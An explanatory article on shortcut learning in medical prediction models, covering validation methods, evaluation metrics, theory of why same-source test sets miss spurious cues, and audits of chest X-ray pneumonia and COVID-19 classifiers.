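# Models that passed accuracy validation while relying on spurious shortcuts

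## What accuracy validation measures and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a predictive model gets correct answers by using a cue that merely correlates with them, instead of what its developers want it to detect. Such a model can score very well on new examples because the cue correlates with the correct answers there too. Researchers have documented shortcut learning in image recognition, language processing and medicine, where models estimate the chance of a disease from an X-ray or a patient's record.

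In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, chest X-rays of infected patients were scarce. Most research groups took theirs from one public repository and added X-rays of uninfected people from other collections. One group combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays, and reported 98% accuracy. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of every image, removing most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to name the collection each image came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, it scored 0.92 or higher for every pair of collections. A classifier could therefore have labelled the COVID-19 images correctly just by recognising the repository. This makes high accuracy on merged collections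 weak evidence of detecting the disease, although the experiment does not prove that any particular published classifier relied on this shortcut.

### From training data to patients

A model derives its decision rule from a set of examples called the training set. Developers then score it on a held-out test, which consists of examples from the same source that they kept out of training. Statisticians call this internal validation. The simplest version splits the data once at random. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into several groups and test on each group in turn, training on the others each time. Researchers often describe the two parts of a random split as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call this a misnomer in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. The two parts contain different patients but come from the same dataset.

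External validation uses data from a place, period or population not used to build the model. Mansmann and Ön (2025) write in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that internal validation checks reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation checks whether the model still works on other patients (transportability).

Both steps can run entirely on old records. Prospective evaluation follows new patients as they arrive. It can start with a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions in real time but the treating clinicians do not see them. After that, clinicians see the output and act on it. Evidence from prospective evaluation is scarce. HealthDay (2026) reported that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues examined 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. They could link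 only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found three that had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review which found that silent trials also vary widely in method.

The word "validated" can refer to very different amounts of testing. Collins and colleagues consider the word misleading, partly because readers may think it means a model has been approved for clinical use.

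### What the scores count

The most common headline figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in external validation. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

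That change would ruin the model's calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% have the disease.

To act on a model's output, clinicians need a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it can be low even when the AUROC is high.

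*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the second silent trial, 75 of the 711 kidneys were obstructed, and the model had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. The table scales those results to 1,000 patients, counting each kidney as one patient.

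| | Obstructed | Not obstructed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 102 | 412 | 514 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 483 | 486 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of 514 flags, 102 are correct and the rest are false alarms, a positive predictive value of about 20%. This is partly because the team chose a threshold that favoured sensitivity, since a missed obstruction does more harm than an unnecessary check. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value makes a model "useful" by itself, because usefulness depends on how much harm each type of error does.

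Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies in which AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, but positive predictive values were only 6% to 17%. They also considered a hypothetical algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to have the outcome as someone who does not. Among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm, about 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66% of its flags would be correct. For suicide in the general population, which has a yearly rate of 0.01%, 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

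All of these measure how often, or how closely, the output matches the label. A model that bases its output on lung tissue can get the same values on all of them as one that bases its output on the source of the image.

### What makes a decision rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It classifies all possible decision rules, meaning ways of getting from an input to an answer, by the data on which they work. Most rules fail even on the training data. Rules that rely on overfitting features work on the training data but fail on a held-out test from the same source. The rules that also pass the held-out test include both shortcuts and the intended rule. These can be distinguished only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule keeps working and the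 shortcut fails.

In one toy example, researchers trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on new images with the same layout. The network had learned position, so its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers placed the objects elsewhere.

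Defining shortcuts by their failure on new data can miss cues that are irrelevant to the disease but also present at the next hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) documented this possibility for patient positioning in COVID-19 X-rays. More recent definitions focus on the cue itself. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes shortcuts as cues with a spurious link to the label and no relation to the meaning of the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) similarly describes them as correlations with no causal relation to the target task, and lists "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other names for them. By these definitions, a shortcut is a decision rule that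 works on the data used to build and test a model but depends on a cue unrelated to the intended task. Such a rule often fails on other data, but the definition does not require it to.

Someone has to specify the intended task before a cue can be called a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is a good cue for sorting an archive by whether the patient had a collapsed lung, but it is a shortcut for a tool meant to alert doctors to collapsed lungs they have not yet noticed.

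### Problems that look like shortcuts

Overfitting also produces a high score that later drops. Collins and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted death after injury from four clinical predictors and ten that were pure noise. When they built it on small samples and scored it on the same patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all 20,207 patients. Developers can also overfit to a held-out test set if they try many random splits or many versions of a model and report the best result. A fresh sample from the same source will expose both kinds of overfitting but not a shortcut, because the fresh sample contains the same cue.

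Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use, can make a model less accurate even if it relies on nothing spurious. One reason is purely statistical, because patients are harder to rank by risk when they are more alike. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the lower figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from a more uniform group of patients.

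The kidney model's performance dropped in its first silent trial mostly because the image file format had changed, so the drop alone didn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney. Kwong and colleagues suspected changes in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but correcting for those barely helped. The original images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC of the image-only version rose to 0.84.

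A badly chosen label causes a different problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs. Because the algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness, and access to care was unequal, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients at the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have increased the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model can have this fault even if it predicts cost accurately and uses only relevant information. External validation would not reveal the fault if the new test also used cost as the label.

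A drop in accuracy at another hospital does not by itself prove that a model relied on a shortcut. Such drops are very common. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites an analysis of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUROC or more. Differences in scanner hardware, imaging protocols and patient demographics all contribute, so attributing a drop to a shortcut requires ruling out these other explanations.

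### Three kinds of cue

Some cues reveal where the data came from. Achara and colleagues list the hospital that took an image, the make of the scanner and the text markers that radiographers place on X-rays. These cues predict the label when the proportion of sick patients differs between sources. The source is then a confounder, because it varies with both the image and the label. Müller and Berens found that how much models relied on shortcuts depended on how strongly their training data were confounded. Networks can also infer sex and race from brain scans in which clinicians generally cannot identify them. These traits can act as shortcuts if, for example, men make up a larger share of a dataset's sick patients than of its healthy ones.

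Other cues are traces of treatment already given. Doctors put devices into patients because those patients are ill, so the device and the disease label occur together in the data, as *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes. The usual example is the chest drain, which researchers still use to test new methods. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a test set of 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain, and reports accuracy for the group in which the model does worst. A model that relies on drains will miss collapsed lungs in patients without one, and an average over ordinary hospital data could hide this.

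The remaining cues exist because a clinician already suspected a diagnosis. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders a blood culture. A doctor who suspects a fracture may mark the X-ray request as urgent, and a dermatologist may draw on the skin around a worrying mole before removing it. When a model receives such information, part of its accuracy comes from the clinician's judgement. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs include information that exists only because someone already knows or suspects the answer.

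A marker style peculiar to one hospital will probably stop working as a shortcut at the next, so external validation has a fair chance of catching it. But doctors everywhere insert drains and order blood cultures, so a model that relies on those may keep a good AUROC at each new hospital. It may still do little for patients whom doctors have not yet treated or suspected of having the condition, and those are often the patients for whom a hospital wants the tool.

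### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can prove that a certain test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Such a proof applies to any model that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether a particular model relies on the shortcut.

An audit across sites measures how much accuracy a model loses at hospitals that did not supply its training data. The result is direct evidence of whether the model works at new sites, but weaker evidence of why. Auditors need to check other explanations for a loss, such as a change in file format or patient mix, before attributing it to a spurious cue. A model that keeps its accuracy may still rely on a spurious cue, because some of these cues are also predictive at other hospitals.

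Controlled experiments come closest to establishing the cause, because researchers change, balance or remove one cue and keep the rest fixed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on hospital variables such as scanner model and order priority. However, an experiment covers only the cues someone thought to examine. Many experiments also use models trained on deliberately skewed data, which can show that a shortcut is learnable but not how often it occurs in products.

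Studies of a system in use, such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted hospital warning tool, can show whether alerts arrive before or after clinicians have begun to act. This is the most direct kind of evidence about benefit to patients, but also the hardest to interpret, because patients, staff and record-keeping all change at once and the model can alter the outcomes it predicts. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

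## Theory: why a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

Suppose each patient at a hospital is a random draw from a distribution P, which sets how often each combination of image and label occurs. The error of a model f under P, written R_P(f), is the probability that f mislabels a patient drawn from P. Developers do not know P, so they cannot compute R_P(f), but they can estimate it with a held-out test. If the test patients are also drawn from P and were not used in training, the share that f mislabels is an unbiased estimate of R_P(f). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about how the model will perform on future data from P.

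Patients at another hospital, or at the same one five years later, come from a different distribution Q. The held-out test gives no information about R_Q(f) without an assumption about how Q relates to P. Two possible worlds could have the same home hospital but different second hospitals. The test patients come from P in both worlds, so each possible test result has the same probability in both, and no analysis of the results can distinguish the two worlds. Two models can therefore have the same error under P but very different errors under Q when they use different cues and the link between one of the cues and the label changes.

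Better training does not remove the problem. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible error under P can perform almost perfectly on P and still fail on another distribution.

### One sign, one marker and three hospitals

In this example, half of the patients are ill. At every hospital, a genuine sign of the disease appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so it matches the label 80% of the time. Each X-ray also carries a marker in one of two styles. At the home hospital, the style matches the label 95% of the time, perhaps because one ward takes most of the X-rays of ill patients and uses its own markers. One model uses only the sign and another uses only the marker, so each model's accuracy is the rate at which its cue matches the label.

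| Hospital | Marker matches label | Accuracy of sign model | Accuracy of marker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Hospital A, where marker style has nothing to do with illness | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Hospital B, where wards work much as they do at home | 90% | 80% | 90% |

On the held-out test at home, the marker model is 15 percentage points more accurate than the sign model. At Hospital A it does no better than chance, so external validation there would reveal the shortcut. At Hospital B it loses only five points and still beats the sign model. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the marker model at two of the three hospitals, and at any other hospital where the marker matches the label more than 80% of the time. A model that relies on a shortcut can thus pass external validation, and DeGrave and colleagues found that some COVID-19 shortcuts did carry over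 to new hospitals.

Giving one model both cues does not help. If the sign and the marker err independently, the odds of illness at the home hospital are 19 to 4 when the marker points to illness and the sign does not (0.95 × 0.2 against 0.05 × 0.8). The most accurate rule at home therefore follows the marker whenever the two disagree. Its yes-or-no answers are identical to the marker model's, so it would also score 50% at Hospital A.

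A larger test set does not help either. The 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 95% extends about 0.4 percentage points each way with 10,000 home images, and about 0.04 points with a million. The developers would know the home accuracy very precisely but would have learned nothing about Hospital A, because none of the images show how Hospital A uses its markers.

In about 500 of the 10,000 home images, the marker and the label disagree. The marker model gets all of these wrong, while the sign model gets about 400 right, but the overall score doesn't show this difference. Scoring those 500 images separately would reveal the shortcut, but someone would first have to suspect the marker and record its style. The check also requires images where the shortcut and the label disagree, and the training pictures of stars and moons, for instance, had none.

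### Underspecification

The marker model has lower error under P because the marker is the better predictor there. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural, since any model with the lowest error under P must use the spurious cue. Their example is the ink around suspicious moles, which may reflect information that the photograph does not contain.

Now suppose the marker matched the label only 80% of the time in data from the original source, the same rate as the sign. Both models would score equally on the held-out test, so something other than accuracy would determine which one the developers got. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with nearly equal held-out performance. The result may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights, among other things.

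To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the usual held-out test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

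The same researchers also examined a medical shortcut, using a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the hospital records of 703,782 US veterans. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker that defines the condition, during the morning round, but they may take extra samples at other times from patients who worry them. The timing of a test can therefore reveal a clinician's concern regardless of its result.

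The team trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On a 100-point measure of how well a model combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the held-out test. The team then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Scores fell and spread out, and the changes affected one version far more than another that differed only in its seed. The models clearly differed in how much they relied on timing, which is partly a legitimate signal because kidney function varies over the day.

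A version trained without any time stamps did equally well on the held-out test, whereas giving up the marker in the earlier example would lower accuracy by 15 points. If a process is merely underspecified, developers can rule out a known shortcut without lowering the test score, but in a structural conflict they have to accept a lower score on test data from the same source as the training data. In either case, a validation result applies to one particular trained model, because retraining with the same data and code can produce a model with the same score and different shortcuts.

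### Why training tends to favour easy cues

When several rules have similar scores, both chance and simplicity bias affect which one a neural network learns. Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones. It often favours shortcuts, because a marker in the corner of an image is easier to detect than a faint change in lung tissue.

The bias can lead a model to a shortcut even when the genuine feature is the better predictor. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with two inputs. The genuine feature always matches the label, and the cue matches it with probability α. Each input also has a strength, which is the size of the number that the model receives. The condition for the model to favour the cue is

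cue strength × (2α − 1) > genuine feature strength.

The term 2α − 1 is 0 when the cue is no better than guessing and 1 when it is always right. For a cue that matches the label 95% of the time, the term is 0.9, so the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the genuine feature. At 75%, the term is 0.5, so the cue has to be more than twice as strong. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed where the formula predicted.

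LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each example is a long list of inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither input predicts the label on its own, so the network has to learn to combine them. The third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in nearly all examples. The other inputs are noise.

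They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Because the third input predicts the label by itself, the network's weights on it start to grow almost immediately, then grow exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. These examples cause only small adjustments, so training slows before the network has learned the XOR rule.

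As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on those where it does not. This happens even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The network would score close to 100% on a held-out test because examples that contradict the shortcut are rare.

The proof covers only extremely strong shortcuts, for which the share of contradicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too, but does not forget the shortcut. The theorem also concerns a two-layer network and artificial data, so it explains how a shortcut can keep a network from learning the intended rule, but does not show how often this happens in medical models.

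More training data can help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels as briefly as possible. The description consists of a rule and corrections for the labels it gets wrong. A complicated rule takes longer to state but may need fewer corrections. Suppose a marker rule is right 95% of the time and a complicated genuine rule is right 99% of the time. The genuine rule then saves about 0.2 bits per label on corrections. If it takes 2,000 more bits to state, it gives the shorter description overall only when there are more than about 9,700 training examples.

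In experiments on partly artificial data, neural networks moved from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts. But extra data from the home hospital will not displace a shortcut that is both simpler and more accurate there, like the marker that was 15 points more accurate than the sign. Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases where less data is safer, because it keeps a model from learning complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

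Design choices also affect the bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Networks with the standard activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) relied mostly on the digit, the simpler half. Changing only this function could shift reliance towards either half, but it did not eliminate shortcut learning.

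Simplicity bias does not always favour the shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a training method that learns different features at a more even pace. The researchers added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but it concentrated on the pixel when it was bright, and Muon did better.

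### When a stable shortcut is a legitimate predictor

At Hospital B, the marker model is right for 90% of patients and the sign model for 80%. A hospital manager could reasonably ask why the hospital shouldn't use the marker model. Under some definitions, the marker would not count as a spurious cue. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes one under which a correlation is spurious only if people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

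There is considerable evidence that discarding non-causal information can make predictions worse. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models given every available feature with models given only the features the researchers judged to be causes of the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis and death in hospital. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on the original population and on a new one. Their accuracy also fell no more between the two populations than that of the models with only causal features.

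This supports using stable correlations, but it is weaker evidence for using shortcuts. Many non-causal features are consequences of the disease, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes, and a doctor would use those too. The causal models also received very few features, such as five out of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory, because causal features perform better only when the new population differs strongly from the old one.

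Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, calculate how much a new site must differ before a proxy stops helping in a simple case. An outcome has two causes, and the model can observe only one. It can also observe a proxy, a measurement that does not affect the outcome but partly reflects the hidden cause. For a model trained on undisturbed data, their equations give an average squared error of 2 without the proxy and 1.5 with it. If the proxy becomes noisier at a new site, this advantage shrinks. It disappears when the variance of the proxy's noise reaches three times its original value, and beyond that point the model would do better without the proxy. A change in the average level of the hidden cause instead makes the proxy more useful.

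The first condition for relying on a shortcut is that its link to the label stays strong enough wherever and whenever the model is used. The marker, for example, must match the label in more than 80% of cases. How the link arose gives some indication of whether it will last. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between water birds and watery backgrounds, from those that arise during data collection. If a link exists only because someone merged two archives, there is no reason to expect it at a hospital that contributed to neither.

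Good results at a few outside sites do not establish that the link between cue and label is stable. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular tests on outside data never change this link enough to harm a model that relies on the cue. Such a model will pass these tests whether or not the link holds elsewhere.

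The link also has to hold for the patients who most need a correct answer, and an average can hide its failure in that group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the original collections were usually more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images on which this pattern reversed. They found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433 images, where the correlation was −0.60.

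Such a search tends to turn up whatever the researchers are looking for, but the team checked the result on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets showed no reversal, and neither did the images that models most often got wrong. The reversal suggests that features that raised accuracy on the original collections lowered it for a large group of new patients, but it does not show which features these were.

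Finally, the cue has to be present when the model makes its prediction, and it has to give clinicians information they do not already have. Ink around a mole gives them no new information, even if dermatologists always draw it the same way, because they draw it only after they suspect the mole.

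## Audits of chest X-ray classifiers at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that read X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They believed this was the first such test. They trained DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network, to detect pneumonia. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

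Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was so high partly because most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labeling criteria were also looser, since a scan counted as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The table gives the AUROC of each model on test images that it had not seen in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
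|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's AUC fell by 0.085 at the NIH. Neither model's drop in Indiana was statistically significant, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

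The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUROC is calculated by comparing pairs of one positive and one negative case. In the pooled test, almost three quarters of the pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without using the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.861.

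A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. It relied heavily on laterality markers, the metal tokens that radiographers place in the picture to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

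The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Another network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai images as coming from either the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built and tested entirely at Mount Sinai could have used the scanner as a cue for pneumonia.

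To test whether pneumonia models exploit such differences, the team built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on the pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the rise in the pooled scores is large, and its cause is clear because the team deliberately changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

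### Rebuilding the COVID-19 classifiers

In early COVID-19 research, this imbalance was complete. Positive images came from one source and negative images from others, so any consistent difference between the two groups predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues called this worst-case confounding in a study released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

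DeGrave's team could not simply test the published models. Research groups tended to publish directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and the same directions can produce a range of models, DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore built a representative network, again a DenseNet-121, and made hundreds of variants. Their results describe a common way of building COVID-19 classifiers and do not measure any one group's model.

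They assembled two datasets:

| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 408, collected from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from the NIH Clinical Center |
| Spanish | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

The mixed dataset followed the usual practice. The Spanish dataset was meant to be a fairer test, because both halves came from the same region and the same research team had published them. However, the halves still covered different years and different sets of hospitals.

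DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the mixed dataset and calculated the AUROC on held-out images from that dataset and on the Spanish images. Scores on the held-out images were high, but they report that half of the predictive performance disappeared on the Spanish images. This presumably means half of the margin above 0.5, the AUROC from guessing, as in a fall from 1.0 to 0.75.

The researchers had expected networks trained on the Spanish dataset to generalize better because both of its classes came from one region. These networks also scored well on held-out images but poorly on the other dataset.

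They then tested several other explanations for the loss:

- Large networks might be especially prone to learning confounders. But AlexNet and a much simpler statistical model lost as much as DenseNet-121.
- The network had learned to predict 14 other findings alongside COVID-19. Training it on COVID-19 alone did not help.
- The label might have meant different things in the two datasets. Images in publications probably show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained.

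DeGrave and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation, but these checks do not exclude every alternative. A difference in image processing can also make a legitimate rule fail, as the change of file format did in the kidney model. Their work on the images themselves provides stronger evidence.

### Finding the cues and moving them

The team first made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative sources, and arrows that appeared only in images from publications. Other highlighted areas included the image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

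Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and another to do the reverse. The networks had to change whatever distinguished the two sources. They made the lungs more or less opaque, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the changed features included most of what the classifiers used.

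This still did not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers, so the researchers swapped only the laterality markers between one COVID-positive image and one negative image. The swap multiplied the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million and divided those in the positive image by about 280.

Because any edit to an image might disturb a network, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images as a control. Only four raised the odds in the negative image more than the marker had, and none lowered the odds in the positive image as much. The marker's content clearly mattered, at least in this pair.

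A similar experiment tested the patient's position. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again a larger increase than 996 of 1,000 random patches produced.

### Cues that also work at the next hospital

News coverage of the study concentrated on markers and arrows, which help a classifier only where the same styles go with the same diagnoses. Less familiar is the study's finding that some cues carry over between datasets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or an X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back) performed well on both datasets. The difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both.

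Projection and positioning could plausibly correlate with illness at almost any hospital. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that staff use the front-to-back view for very sick patients who cannot move, because the standard view is impractical. A classifier that has learned to associate this view with COVID-19 may keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital, even if it finds no sign of the virus in the lungs.

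The networks' performance on the other dataset may therefore also rest partly on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues went further and concluded that only a minority of performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reasoned that half was lost on the other dataset because some cues did not carry over, and that some of the remainder came from cues that did. They measured the loss but inferred that shortcuts contributed to the remainder. They showed that the cues were available in both datasets and that moving the shoulders changed the output, but they did not show how much of the external AUROC depended on such cues.

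A shortcut that carries over to other hospitals may be statistically sound. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gave the example of a system that infers from the X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate of the chance of disease because the disease is more common in older people. He called this "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age would count it twice by relying on the system's estimate.

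### Removing the obvious cues

Developers could solve the problem by cropping out markers and arrows if those were the only shortcuts. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs. They also avoided images copied from publications and used data as close to the original files as they could get. The task was to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia.

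A network trained on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH scored 1.00 on held-out images from those sources but 0.38 on images from other sources. A score well below 0.5 suggests the network had learned differences between the sources that happened to be associated with the opposite diagnosis in the new data. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia training images both came from the Valencia region, the network scored 0.96 on held-out images and 0.63 on images from other sources. Both experiments agree with DeGrave and colleagues' findings, even though the markers were mostly gone.

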